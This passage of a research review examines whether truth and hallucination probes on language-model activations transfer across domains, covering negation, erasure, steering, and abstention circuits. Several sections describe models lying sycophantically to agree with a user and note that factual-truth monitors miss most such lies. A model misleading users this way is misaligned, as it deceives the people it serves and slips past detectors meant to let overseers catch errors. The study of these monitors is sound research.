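A probe's retained share can differ greatly depending on whether its gain over chance in the test domain is divided by its gain in the training domain or by the gain from training on the test domain. The probe trained on moral questions had an AUROC of 0.530 on code, a gain of 0.030 over chance. This is 9% of its gain on moral questions, but 35% of the gain from training on code. Over the whole grid of training and test domains, the mean AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains, so both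 calculations give an average retained share of 22%.

Vaddi and Vaddi tested "hallucination neurons", a small set of neurons whose activity predicts errors. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the size of its effect on the layer's output. They then fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, which leaves a short list of neurons for each domain.

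The "hallucinations" in this study include mistakes other than false statements of fact. The financial task was to label the sentiment of a sentence, the code task was to spot security flaws, and the moral task was to judge conduct. Without these three tasks, the average AUROC is 0.820 within a domain and 0.615 across domains, and the share of above-chance AUROC retained across domains rises to 36%.

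Most of what remains comes from transfer between law and science. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that this is because both require structured reasoning, but the question format may also explain it, since both tests were multiple-choice and the general questions were open-ended. Testing the legal probe on open-ended legal questions would help separate the two explanations.

Some individual results were far below chance. In one model, the probe trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral questions, meaning it usually gave higher error scores to right answers than to wrong ones. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that some neurons signal errors in one domain and correct answers in another. The probe may instead respond to which answer the model chose. If a model makes most of its mistakes on moral questions by answering "wrong", a probe that assigns higher error scores to the opposite answer will tend to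 score right answers as more likely errors. Some test sets were also very small, with as few as 26 answers.

The different lists of neurons are weak evidence that each domain has its own mechanism. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained a classifier on the same domain with a different random seed, the old and new lists shared on average only 47% of their combined neurons. The fall in AUROC is better evidence because it does not depend on which of several equally useful neurons the classifier selected.

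### From statements to negations and questions

Early results were encouraging. According to a review by Azizian and colleagues, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) found that probes trained on true and false statements about several subjects could judge the truth of statements about another subject. Marks and Tegmark (2024) also studied simple statements and reported more mixed results, although training on statements together with their negations helped.

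Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) then repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment and added negations to the test, which lowered accuracy by roughly 20%. Negation is a hard test because it changes whether a statement is true without changing its subject. A probe that detects whether "Paris" and "France" belong together will correctly label "Paris is in France" as true, but it will also label "Paris is not in France" as true.

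Bao and colleagues replied that the weakness was in the models, not the probes. They trained probes on positive statements about six topics and tested them on the negative versions. The probes worked on none of the topics in Llama 2 7B, four in Llama 3.1 8B, five in Llama 3.1 70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned 70B model. Four kinds of probe gave similar results in the stronger models, which supports their view. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, so a probe barely better than chance would pass.

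They also found that probes trained only on statements worked on trivia questions and on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. On MMLU, these probes generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself. This is unusual because training on the test domain normally helps. It may be that simple statements give a cleaner contrast between true and false, whereas the model may never have learned the answer to a hard exam question. For MMLU, the researchers supplied the right and wrong answers, so the test measured whether the model recognised errors, not whether it would make them.

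### Recall, biology and mathematics

The negative results mostly come from probes trained on a model's own answers. Azizian and colleagues report that Orgad and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a wide range of question sets and found that the probes failed to generalise from one set to another.

Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on each of seven sets of questions and tested it on the other six. Probes transferred well among three sets that mainly require recalling facts (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), but poorly to and from biology questions (BioASQ) and two sets of school mathematics problems. The pattern was similar in three models, at two layers and at two token positions.

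A probe trained on six of the seven sets still did much worse on the seventh than one trained on the seventh alone. A more flexible design, in which a small network chose between 16 non-linear probes for each answer, did no better. But one linear probe trained on all seven sets did almost as well as the seven separate probes. So a single direction can work for all seven tasks, but the labels from six were not enough to find it.

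The loss matters most when the probe has to act as a filter. On the task left out of training, the filter approved on average 52% of right answers and 34% of wrong ones. A random filter would approve the same share of each. In the worst fifth of tests, the filter approved at least 69% of wrong answers. With a method for choosing more cautious cut-offs, it approved on average only 9% of wrong answers, but also only 24% of right ones.

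Suppose a model gives 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones in a new subject. At those average rates, the ordinary filter would pass about 31 right and 14 wrong answers, lowering the error rate from 40% to about 30%. The cautious filter would pass 14 right and 4 wrong, lowering the error rate to about 20%, but it would withhold three quarters of the correct answers.

### Training on many data sets

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, had more success with a much larger collection of 49 data sets covering 17 types of task. They trained on 41 of the sets and tested on the other eight, which came from three types of task not used in training. They tested each of the 1,024 heads, the units that make up Llama 2 7B's attention layers, and combined the outputs of those that best separated correct from incorrect examples, rather than relying on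 one layer.

A probe trained only on TruthfulQA was 82.3% accurate on new questions from that set, but 54.4% accurate on the eight test sets, where guessing gives 50%. Training on all 41 sets raised accuracy on the test sets to 69.2%, and adding training examples from the test sets themselves raised it to 79.1%. The probe therefore achieved 66% of the possible gain over guessing without training on those kinds of task.

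The difference-of-averages probe did slightly better on unfamiliar tasks, at 70.5%, and adding the test sets to its training data raised this only to 71.6%. It retained 95% of its in-domain accuracy, partly because that accuracy was low. Asking the model whether an answer was correct gave 64.8%, which was 4 to 6 points below the transferred probes.

The variety of data sets mattered much more than the number of examples from each. Ten examples per data set gave about the same accuracy as 800. A team could in principle build such a probe with a few hundred labelled examples from enough different sources. This result agrees with the prediction that varied training favours general strategies, though some of the 41 training sets may resemble the test sets.

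The probe could partly be detecting GPT-4's style, because Liu and colleagues mostly used GPT-4 to write convincing false answers for data sets that had none. That could explain why the logistic probe's accuracy on summaries was 93% after training on them but 72% without that training. On short-answer questions, where there is less room for style, accuracy fell only from 75% to 71%. If GPT-4's style appears in many data sets, it could also make transfer look better than it is. Testing the probe on errors made by the model being probed would avoid the problem.

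### Removing the question from the answer

Yao and colleagues made a similar comparison with the model's own answers, training probes on TriviaQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions and testing them on BioASQ. They started from the idea that an answer's activations contain a lot of information about its question. A probe may therefore learn to associate errors with certain subjects, and that association doesn't help when the subjects change.

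They therefore remove the part of the answer's activations that points in the same direction as the question's:

v = h_A − [(h_A · h_Q)/‖h_Q‖²] h_Q

Here *h_A* is the activation vector at the end of the answer and *h_Q* is the one at the end of the question. If *h_A* is (3, 4) and *h_Q* is (2, 0), the method removes (3, 0) and keeps (0, 4). It does this in several layers, then selects the numbers that best separate right from wrong answers in the training data and passes them to a small neural network.

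The next table gives the AUROC on BioASQ. The ordinary probe uses Azaria and Mitchell's design, which reads the answer alone.

| | Ordinary, trained elsewhere | Ordinary, trained on BioASQ | Question removed, trained elsewhere | Question removed, trained on BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.592 | 0.757 | 0.722 | 0.746 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.568 | 0.792 | 0.756 | 0.775 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.553 | 0.817 | 0.767 | 0.784 |
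| Qwen3 30B | 0.636 | 0.832 | 0.775 | 0.800 |

The ordinary probe retained 17–41% of the gain from training on BioASQ, and the new one retained 90–94%. This is the strongest evidence so far that a probe can carry over from general questions to medicine. It also suggests a different explanation for the isolation of biology in Azizian and colleagues' experiment. Their probes may have failed on BioASQ because they relied on the subject of the question, even though a more general signal was available.

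Removing the question accounted for only part of the improvement. Yao and colleagues also tested the two Qwen3 models with the question left in, while still selecting which layers and numbers to give the probe. This selection alone raised the AUROC from 0.553 to 0.661 in the smaller model and from 0.636 to 0.724 in the larger one, at least half of the total improvement in each.

In another of their tests, a probe that saw only the question had an AUROC of 0.711 and 0.730 on BioASQ. It must have been predicting how difficult each question was for the model. This is useful for deciding when to abstain, but such a probe cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. The full method may also rely partly on difficulty, because removing a single direction does not remove all information about the question. Researchers could check this by sampling several answers to each question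 and measuring how well the full method ranks them.

### Stability and language

Luan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models*, tried to make probes more general by training them on how stable the activations are. They reasoned that small disturbances should disrupt a guess but not a well-learned fact. They disturbed the model by rewording the input or adding random noise to the activations, in increasing amounts. The probe received activations from three layers and the size of the disturbance, and was penalised during training if its confidence rose as the disturbance grew.

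They trained these probes on TriviaQA and tested them on PopQA, which asks about lesser-known people and things, and CoQA, which consists of conversations about a passage. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, on a scale of 0 to 100. The probes scored 5 to 16 points below ones trained on the test set in three models, and 18 and 21 points below in the fourth, Falcon 7B.

Chance level on this measure depends on how many answers are right, so the probability the model assigned to its answer is a useful baseline. Against that baseline, the transferred probes retained 37% to 82% of the gain. It is unclear how much the stability training contributed, because Luan and colleagues did not run the same transfer test on an ordinary probe.

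A detector's performance can drop more when the language changes than when the questions change. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) translated 772 TruthfulQA questions into Arabic and tested six models in both languages. They also used HalluScore, a set of questions written for Arabic. Their detector is a small neural network that uses attention patterns, token probabilities and changes in activations between layers.

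Averaged over the six models, a detector trained on English answers retained 51% of the available gain on Arabic answers to the same questions, and one trained on Arabic answers retained 39% on English. Between the two Arabic sets, a detector trained on TruthfulQA retained 110% on HalluScore, which means it did better there than one trained on HalluScore itself. A detector trained on HalluScore retained 72% on TruthfulQA. Alansari and colleagues think HalluScore's examples are more ambiguous and so make poorer training data. The AUROC on HalluScore is also less certain because the models answered most of its questions wrongly, which left few right answers in a test set of 206.

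The averages hide large differences between models. With Phi-4-mini, the detector trained on English scored 0.780 on Arabic, about the same as one trained on Arabic. With Silma, a model adapted for Arabic, it scored 0.433, worse than chance. The questions were the same, so subject matter cannot explain the failure.

### The studies compared

Each retained share in the table below compares a probe trained on another domain with one trained on the test domain. The shares are based on different measures, so small differences between rows mean little.

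| Study | Models | Change of domain | What the labels mark | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, one training set | Llama 2 7B | TruthfulQA to eight other sets | Supplied answers | 15% |
| Liu and colleagues, 41 training sets | Llama 2 7B | To three new types of task | Supplied answers | 66% (logistic), 95% (averages) |
| Bao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Statements to MMLU questions | Supplied statements and answers | Over 100% for most probes |
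| Azizian and colleagues | Three models, up to 8B | Between seven question sets | Model's own answers | High among recall sets, low elsewhere |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | Five models, 3B–8B | Between six subjects and tasks | Model's own answers and classifications | 22% |
| Yao and colleagues, ordinary probe | Four models, 2B–30B | General to biomedical questions | Model's own answers | 17–41% |
| Yao and colleagues, question removed | The same four | General to biomedical questions | Model's own answers | 90–94% |
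| Luan and colleagues | Four models, 4B–8B | TriviaQA to PopQA and CoQA | Model's own answers | 37–82% |
| Alansari and colleagues | Six models, up to 14B | English to Arabic and back | Model's own answers | 39–51% |
| Alansari and colleagues | The same six | Between two Arabic sets | Model's own answers | 72–110% |

Answer format explains some of the disagreement. It could account for the link between law and science in Vaddi and Vaddi's grid, and the Arabic results show that changing the form of the text can make a detector fail even when the questions stay the same. But Bao and colleagues' probes transferred fairly well from statements to questions, so a change of format doesn't always prevent transfer.

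The meaning of the labels should also matter. A probe trained on supplied falsehoods can detect an error only if the model has learned something that conflicts with it, while one trained on the model's own mistakes can also use signs that the model was guessing. In a related result, Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on one type of truth worked on four others, but probes trained on flattering answers did not. However, the table has both high and low shares for each kind of label, so the labels cannot be the main explanation.

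The evidence is stronger that the number of training sets matters. Liu and colleagues kept the model and the test sets the same, and accuracy on unfamiliar tasks generally rose as they added types of task to the training data. Azizian and colleagues' failure with six training sets is consistent with this, because six may be too few, especially when several are alike. Still, Yao and colleagues got both very poor and very good transfer from the same three training sets by changing how they built the probe. Training on varied tasks therefore seems to be one way to stop a probe from relying on the subject of the question, and directly removing information about the subject is another.

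Evidence is mixed on whether truth probes transfer better in larger models. More capable models handled negation better, but Vaddi and Vaddi found no consistent trend between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Yao and colleagues' ordinary probe did worst on the 14B model and best on the 30B model. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Mistral 7B reached 77.1% on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 73.9% for the larger but older Llama 2 13B. Capability may matter more than size, but nobody has run the full set of transfer tests on frontier models.

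The remaining explanation is that errors of knowledge and errors of reasoning leave different signs in the model. This fits the finding that probes transfer poorly between recall and mathematics, and the similar pattern in calibration training. A model may get a birthday wrong because it remembers the date weakly, but get a sum wrong because of one bad step in otherwise confident work. Azizian and colleagues report that a 2025 study of reasoning models also found that probes transferred to similar data sets but failed when the type of reasoning changed.

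Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, looked for the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning. They built one detector that uses the true labels of the steps it judges, and trained a second to imitate it without labels. The first transferred well between data sets and models, but the second failed to transfer. They conclude that a general signal exists but is hard to recover. However, the first detector measures each step's distance from the average of the correct steps in the same solution. The correct steps are part of that average, so they will tend to lie closer to it than wrong steps do, even if the model has no signal of error. The first detector's success is therefore weak evidence of a general signal.

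A clearer test would apply Yao and colleagues' method to mathematics. If a probe trained on general questions kept most of its gain there, the failures so far would seem to come from how researchers build probes. If it worked on biomedical questions but not on mathematics, that would suggest the two kinds of error need different detectors.

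## The internal structure of truth representations: erasure and steering experiments

When a truth probe fails outside its training domain, the model may have no signal common to both domains, or it may have one that the probe missed. Transfer scores alone cannot distinguish these cases. Researchers have therefore compared the directions that different probes use, erased some to see which probes stop working, and added some to the activations to see whether the model's answers change.

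### Why transfer scores are ambiguous

Suppose a model's activations have a few coordinates, each with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1. A probe of length 1 gives true statements a score that is higher than that of false ones by *d* on average. The gap between a random true statement and a random false one then has mean *d* and standard deviation √2, so

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*.

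In domain A, the average true statement differs from the average false one by (1, 3, 0). In domain B, the difference is (1, 0, 3). The first coordinate is a truth signal shared by both domains, and each domain also has a stronger private one. The best probe for each domain points along that domain's difference, so the cosine between the two probes is only 0.1. The table shows how several probes perform, including on a domain C that has the shared signal and its own private coordinate. The last two rows show results after removing the shared signal from every domain.

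| Shared signal | Probe | On A | On B | On C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Trained on A | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Present | Shared coordinate only | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Present | Trained on A and B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Removed | Trained on A | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Removed | Trained on A and B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.50 |

The probe trained on domain A nearly fails on domain B even when the two domains share a signal, because it weights A's private coordinate three times as heavily as the shared one. A shared direction can therefore exist even when transfer fails. Success after joint training doesn't prove that one exists, because even without a shared signal, the joint probe scores 0.93 on both domains by adding the two private signals together.

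Only a test on domain C, which supplied no training data, can show whether the joint probe contains anything shared, and with two training domains the evidence is weak (0.62 against 0.50). More training domains would strengthen it, because the shared signal adds up across domains while each private signal counts only once. The score on a new domain would be 0.67 with six training domains of this kind and 0.74 with 41, close to the limit of 0.76. This may partly explain why Liu and colleagues' probe, trained on 41 data sets, transferred better than probes trained on a few.

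*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports a real case of a shared signal that ordinary probes missed. The researchers restricted probes on Llama 3.1 8B to a few principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most. With the right components, the probes detected deception in three unfamiliar data sets almost as well as probes trained on those sets. The equivalent step in the example is dropping A's private coordinate, which raises the score of A's probe on B from 0.59 to 0.76. Choosing the right components is hard. When a language model chose them by reading examples of text that activated each one, the probes closed 78% of the gap on one data set but only 25% on another.

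### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues propose that models have truth directions of every degree of generality, from one that works everywhere to others that work in a single domain. They call this the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis. Most of their tests used Llama 3.3 70B and five types of statement:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
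- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C")
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical, where the model calls a described action wrong or not wrong.

They also built two sets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science questions, then asked again with an invented biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. The response counted as a lie if the model dropped its original answer and agreed with the user. The matching honest case had the same question and biography, but the user preferred the model's original answer. The other set reversed what the user expects by telling the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement went against the request and counted as the lie.

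Probes trained on any of the five types worked well on the other four. For example, probes trained on definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. But they scored only about 0.55 on both kinds of lying. A monitor built on factual statements would therefore miss most cases where a model contradicts its own first answer by endorsing a user's mistake.

The probe trained on reversed expectations scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, well below chance. This may be partly because the labels marked true statements as lies, so a probe that had learned literal truth would rank ordinary statements backwards.

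A probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each as the best single-domain probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that the narrower probes failed to find it. Their direction does work on every domain they tested, but it may be only a sum of signals that are each specific to one domain. A model with thousands of dimensions has plenty of room for such signals. If ten domains shared no signal but each had its own with a separation of 6, enough for near-perfect detection, a joint probe would still score 0.91 on all ten.

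The good transfer among the five types is stronger evidence of a shared signal, because no probe was trained on data from the domain it was tested on. Transfer to sycophancy was weaker under the same test. Probes trained on four of the five types (all but ethical) scored 0.62 on sycophancy in the 70B chat model and 0.59 in Llama 3.1 8B.

In the base versions of both models, the figure was 0.74, so post-training seems to have moved the representation of sycophantic lying away from those of other falsehoods. Ying and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why chat models flatter users more than base models do, but they did not test whether the change in geometry causes the change in behaviour. In two Qwen models, the effect appeared only with a much stronger penalty on the probe's weights.

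### Comparing directions by their scores

Researchers often compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between them. Azizian and colleagues found cosines near zero between probes for different tasks, which suggested that each task has its own truth direction. Ying and colleagues object that the ordinary cosine counts all 8,192 dimensions of the model's activations equally, although their data varied mainly along fewer than 100.

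Suppose two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their cosine is −0.8, so they look almost opposite. But if the activations have a variance of 1 along the first dimension and 0.0001 along the second, the second weight hardly matters, and the two probes give nearly identical scores. The measure that Ying and colleagues use takes this into account:

similarity = (w_A · Σw_B) / √((w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B))

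Here *w_A* and *w_B* are the two probes' weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. This is also the formula for the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. For the two probes above, it gives 0.998.

Across pairs of domains, this similarity predicted the transferred probe's AUROC almost perfectly (R² = 0.98), while the ordinary cosine predicted it much less well (R² = 0.56). The ordinary cosine was close to zero for most pairs, including some where the probe transferred very well. A near-zero cosine is therefore poor evidence that two domains have separate truth signals.

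The figure of 0.98 is less informative about the model than it looks. The comparison uses a probe trained on the test domain, which already ranks the domain's statements almost perfectly, so any other probe whose scores correlate closely with it must rank them well too. Training that probe also requires labels from the test domain, so a team cannot use the measure to forecast transfer to a subject for which it has no labels.

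### Erasing directions in stages

To find directions at both ends of the spectrum, Ying and colleagues removed them from the activations in stages:

1. Train a probe on all domains together, then subtract from every activation the part that lies along the probe's direction.
2. Train a new probe on what remains, subtract its direction too, and continue until five directions are gone.
3. Do the same for smaller groups of domains, such as definitional, empirical and fictional statements.
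4. Train a separate probe for each domain on what is left.

The first direction classified statements with accuracy from 85% (logical) to 100% (an insider trading benchmark), and the next four also worked across domains. The probes from the final step were still accurate in their own domains but close to chance in the others. This is good evidence for domain-specific signals, because if the model had only a general signal, little would have remained for the final probes to detect.

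It is weaker evidence for five separate general signals. An experiment by Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* suggests why. They supplied three models of about 7 billion parameters with right and wrong answers, and subtracted only the direction that joins the average wrong answer to the average right one. Probes trained before the subtraction had an average AUROC of 0.928, and probes trained after it averaged 0.499. Lee and colleagues take this as confirmation that the difference in averages dominates the signal.

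A linear probe's collapse follows mathematically from the two classes having the same average. The logistic loss is then at its minimum when every weight is zero, so no direction can reduce it further. The same would happen in any data set, however complicated its truth signal.

The staged method removes the direction of a fitted probe, which usually differs from the difference in averages because the probe also adjusts for noise that is correlated between dimensions. In Lee and colleagues' data, scoring answers along the difference alone gave an AUROC of 0.834, while the best linear probe reached 0.952. Removing a probe's direction can therefore leave much of the difference in place for the next probe to detect, so the five general directions may each capture part of the same difference.

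Ying and colleagues also ran a more selective test with LEACE, a method that removes all the information a linear probe could use to predict one label. They erased one type of truth, retrained the probes and repeated the transfer tests. Each remaining probe still worked perfectly on its own type, but it now failed on some of the other types and still worked on the rest.

Erasure provides evidence that joint training cannot. If erasing one domain's signal stops transfer between two others, all three must have had something in common, because erasing a signal used by only one domain would not affect the others. When Ying and colleagues fitted a simple model of shared directions to these results, directions shared by three to six domains played the largest roles. The structure looks more like a set of overlapping signals than a single truth direction or a separate one for each domain.

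### Negation and the depth of the layer

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found a simple case of such overlap. Probes trained on affirmative statements often fail on negated ones, and they explained this with two directions, a general one *g* and one *p* whose effect depends on polarity (whether the statement contains a negation):

activation ≈ average + truth × (g + polarity × p)

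"Truth" is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and "polarity" is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. True and false affirmative statements therefore separate along *g* + *p*, and true and false negated ones along *g* − *p*. If *g* is (2, 0) and *p* is (0, 3), these directions are (2, 3) and (2, −3), with a cosine of −0.38. A probe trained on affirmative statements would then rank negated ones backwards, but a probe along *g* alone would rank both kinds correctly.

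A classifier that learned *g* from simple statements of both kinds was 94% accurate on such statements. In scenarios where the model lied or told the truth after some context, it classified 95% of cases correctly, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression. A reader commenting on the summary of *Truth is Universal* asked whether *g* was an elementary feature or a combination of several, and the reply was that a combination could not be ruled out. Like the jointly trained probe, *g* may be a useful direction without being a single signal inside the model.

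In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) measured the reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model. A direction found from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction scored 0.954 on the negated statements.

However, this two-dimensional structure changes with depth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one 9%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33%. In later layers, the general direction explained more than the polarity-dependent one. Probes trained on affirmative statements ranked negated ones almost perfectly backwards at layers 4 to 10, but worked on them from the middle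 of the model onwards.

The two directions may therefore reflect a stage in processing where the model has linked the words in the sentence but has not fully applied the "not". A weaker model may apply it only partly or not at all. Vicidomini found the reversal halfway through the 1.5B model, and Bao and colleagues found that more capable models handle negation better.

Layer depth also affects comparisons between recall and calculation. In the same study, truth became readable in the early to middle layers for simple facts about cities, but much later for arithmetic and for statements that required counting several cities. If researchers compare factual and arithmetic probes at one layer, the factual signal may be fully formed while the arithmetic signal has barely begun to form. This could explain some of the poor transfer between recall and mathematics, but probably not all of it, because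 the hardest tasks had no stable direction at any layer.

Putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement also changed the truth direction, enough that probes trained on the bare statements did not work well on the prompted ones. The facts were the same in both versions, so a difference in prompts alone can cause poor transfer between two data sets.

### Formatting or different kinds of error

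Lee and colleagues tested whether truth directions differ between data sets because of formatting or because the data sets contain different kinds of error. They used TruthfulQA and two sets of dialogues, HaluEval and FaithDial. The average cosine of the true-false differences was 0.116 between data sets, but 0.849 between two halves of TruthfulQA with different categories of question. They conclude that the kind of error matters more than formatting, because the direction stayed nearly the same within one data set and changed between data sets.

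The comparison does not support that conclusion. The two halves of TruthfulQA share both a kind of error and a format, and the other data sets differ from TruthfulQA in both, so a direction that reflected only format would produce the same pattern. A better test would put one kind of error into two formats and two kinds of error into one format. If the direction followed the kind of error, it would be similar across the two formats but differ between the two kinds of error.

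Answer length is unlikely to explain the probes' scores. It predicted the labels with an AUROC of at most 0.61, and adjusting for it changed the scores by 0.003 or less. Style could still explain them, because answers can differ in style without differing in length.

In a smaller experiment, the same researchers took the direction found from supplied answers to TruthfulQA questions and applied it to answers that Qwen2.5-7B had written itself. The AUROC fell from 0.943 to 0.477, which is no better than guessing. The model and the question set were the same, so a change of subject cannot explain the drop. The direction may partly reflect how people wrote the benchmark's true and false answers. A model may also recognise supplied falsehoods through a different process from the one that produces its own errors. The experiment covered only one model and one benchmark, but it is a reason not to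 treat success on supplied statements as evidence about a model's own mistakes.

Part of the difference between data sets probably comes from their content. Vicidomini compared a single truth axis with a probe that could combine many directions. The axis scored 0.938 and the probe 0.989 on common facts, and they scored 0.792 and 0.854 on more obscure facts. On a mixture of those obscure facts and TruthfulQA questions, the axis fell to 0.638, while the probe fell only to 0.841. Vicidomini argues that one axis cannot work for such varied material. But a single axis may work badly on TruthfulQA questions even without the mixing. A comparison on TruthfulQA alone would show which explanation is right.

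### Steering towards truth

Steering tests whether the model uses any of these directions when it writes. Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced an early method, inference-time intervention, in 2023. It finds the attention heads whose activations best separate true from false answers, then shifts those activations in the "true" direction as the model writes. It gave researchers reason to hope that they could use a truth direction to correct a model as well as monitor it.

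Ying and colleagues tested whether general or domain-specific directions do this better. They gave Llama 3.1 8B about 1,000 short factual questions, each with its correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They then added a multiple of each direction to the activations at layer 15 and measured the change in

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer).

The domain-specific directions raised this by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These changes are small. If the correct answer had been ten times as likely as the wrong one, it would become about 10.5 times as likely with a typical domain-specific direction and 9.3 times as likely with the general one. The effects were largest (about +0.10 and −0.11) on questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, and minimal where it favoured the wrong one, so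 steering mostly strengthened correct preferences and corrected few mistakes.

Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the model's answers. In the example, suppose answers in domain A depend only on A's private coordinate, and the joint probe is a sum of two private signals, with direction (0, 0.71, 0.71). Steering along it would still push A's coordinate the right way, at 71% of full strength. So a sum can explain why steering along a general direction helps less than steering along a specific one, but not why it does harm.

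The harm must come from something else in the sum, most likely sycophancy. The general direction's training data included sycophantic lies, and steering along the direction specific to sycophancy hurt factual answers even more than steering along the general one. Ying and colleagues similarly note that the general direction mixes factual and sycophantic signals. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a direction shared by all factual subjects would help. One test would be to train a joint direction on factual statements only and steer the model on a subject left out of the training data.

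Lee and colleagues found a clearer effect within a single data set. Pushing Qwen2.5-7B further along the direction of wrong answers made it less truthful on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, and removing that direction made it more truthful. They compared both changes with ten random directions, an important control because any large disturbance can lower accuracy. They found and tested the direction on the same benchmark, so the experiment does not measure transfer.

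### Recognising what the model knows

A true-false direction also fits poorly with statements about things a model has never learned. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore sorts statements into true, false and neither. Across 16 models, it found that activations do not represent truth and falsehood symmetrically, and that common probes do not provide a reliable direction that transfers. However, a model can abstain without judging whether an answer is true. It may be enough to detect that it doesn't know the subject of the question, and that signal could be general across domains even if the representation of truth is not.

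*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for such a signal in Gemma 2, using questions about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands. For each feature, they calculated how much more often it was active on known entities than on unknown ones, or the reverse. They did this separately for each entity type, ranked the features by their lowest score across the four types, and kept those ranked highest.

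One feature responded to known entities of all four types and another to unknown ones. The second was active on "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and on "Michael Joordan", a misspelling of a famous one. The researchers used all four entity types to select the features for generality, so no type was held out. But the autoencoder learned its features from ordinary text without labels, so its training did not reward adding together signals specific to each type, as a probe trained jointly on all four can.

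Steering along these features changed the chat model's behaviour much more than steering along truth directions did. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature in the 2B model, it refused almost every question about unknown entities of all four types. Strengthening this feature could also make it refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

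The comparison with truth steering needs some caution, because Ferrando and colleagues used steering vectors about twice as long as the activations, though they tested random features at the same strength as a control. They also found a plausible mechanism. When the model recalls a fact, certain attention heads copy information from the entity's name to the end of the question, and the "unknown" feature makes those heads attend less to the name.

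These features indicate familiarity with a name, which doesn't mean the model has the fact. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post, reports similar features that seem to be shared between languages. In Arabic, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, but steering still worked on that wrong answer. So the signal may carry over to a language in which the model gets the fact wrong.

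*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found signs of related circuits in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, the model declines to answer by default, and features for familiar entities switch this default off. The model can hallucinate when it recognises a name but lacks the particular fact. This suggests a risk in specialised subjects, where a model may recognise a drug's name without having learned its dose. The evidence comes from selected cases, since Lindsey and colleagues obtained satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

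### A circuit for answering or abstaining

Nguyen and colleagues studied the next step, when a model begins either to answer or to say "I don't know". They attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and every MLP sublayer (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) in ten models. Training adjusted the gates to widen the gap between answerable and unanswerable questions. The researchers then pushed all the gates toward open, and in a separate run toward closed, and kept the components whose gates resisted the push. The resulting circuits, one per model, contained a median of 5.2% of the model's components.

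Components that promote answering tended to be in earlier layers than those that promote abstaining. When a model wrongly answered an unanswerable question, support for answering built up through most of the network, and the late layers' contribution towards abstaining was too weak to reverse it. This may explain why a model can contain a good signal that a question has no answer and still answer it.

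The interventions only partly support the division into two groups. Moderately amplifying the components that favour abstaining cut wrongly answered questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, as expected. But it also raised wrongly declined ones from 32.0% to 41.5%, so the models became more cautious without getting better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Switching off the components that supposedly favour answering changed 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way, the opposite of the expected effect. Those components seem to carry information about whether a question is answerable, not just push the models to answer.

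Reading the circuit's activity worked better than amplifying it. Nguyen and colleagues used three sets of questions to train a small network on the activity of the circuit's components. The network decided when to abstain 12.2 percentage points more accurately than the models did, and wrongly declined questions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. On HotpotQA and SelfAware, which supplied no training examples, it beat the models' own decisions for all 12 models tested (the original ten and two larger ones), by an average of 6.9 points.

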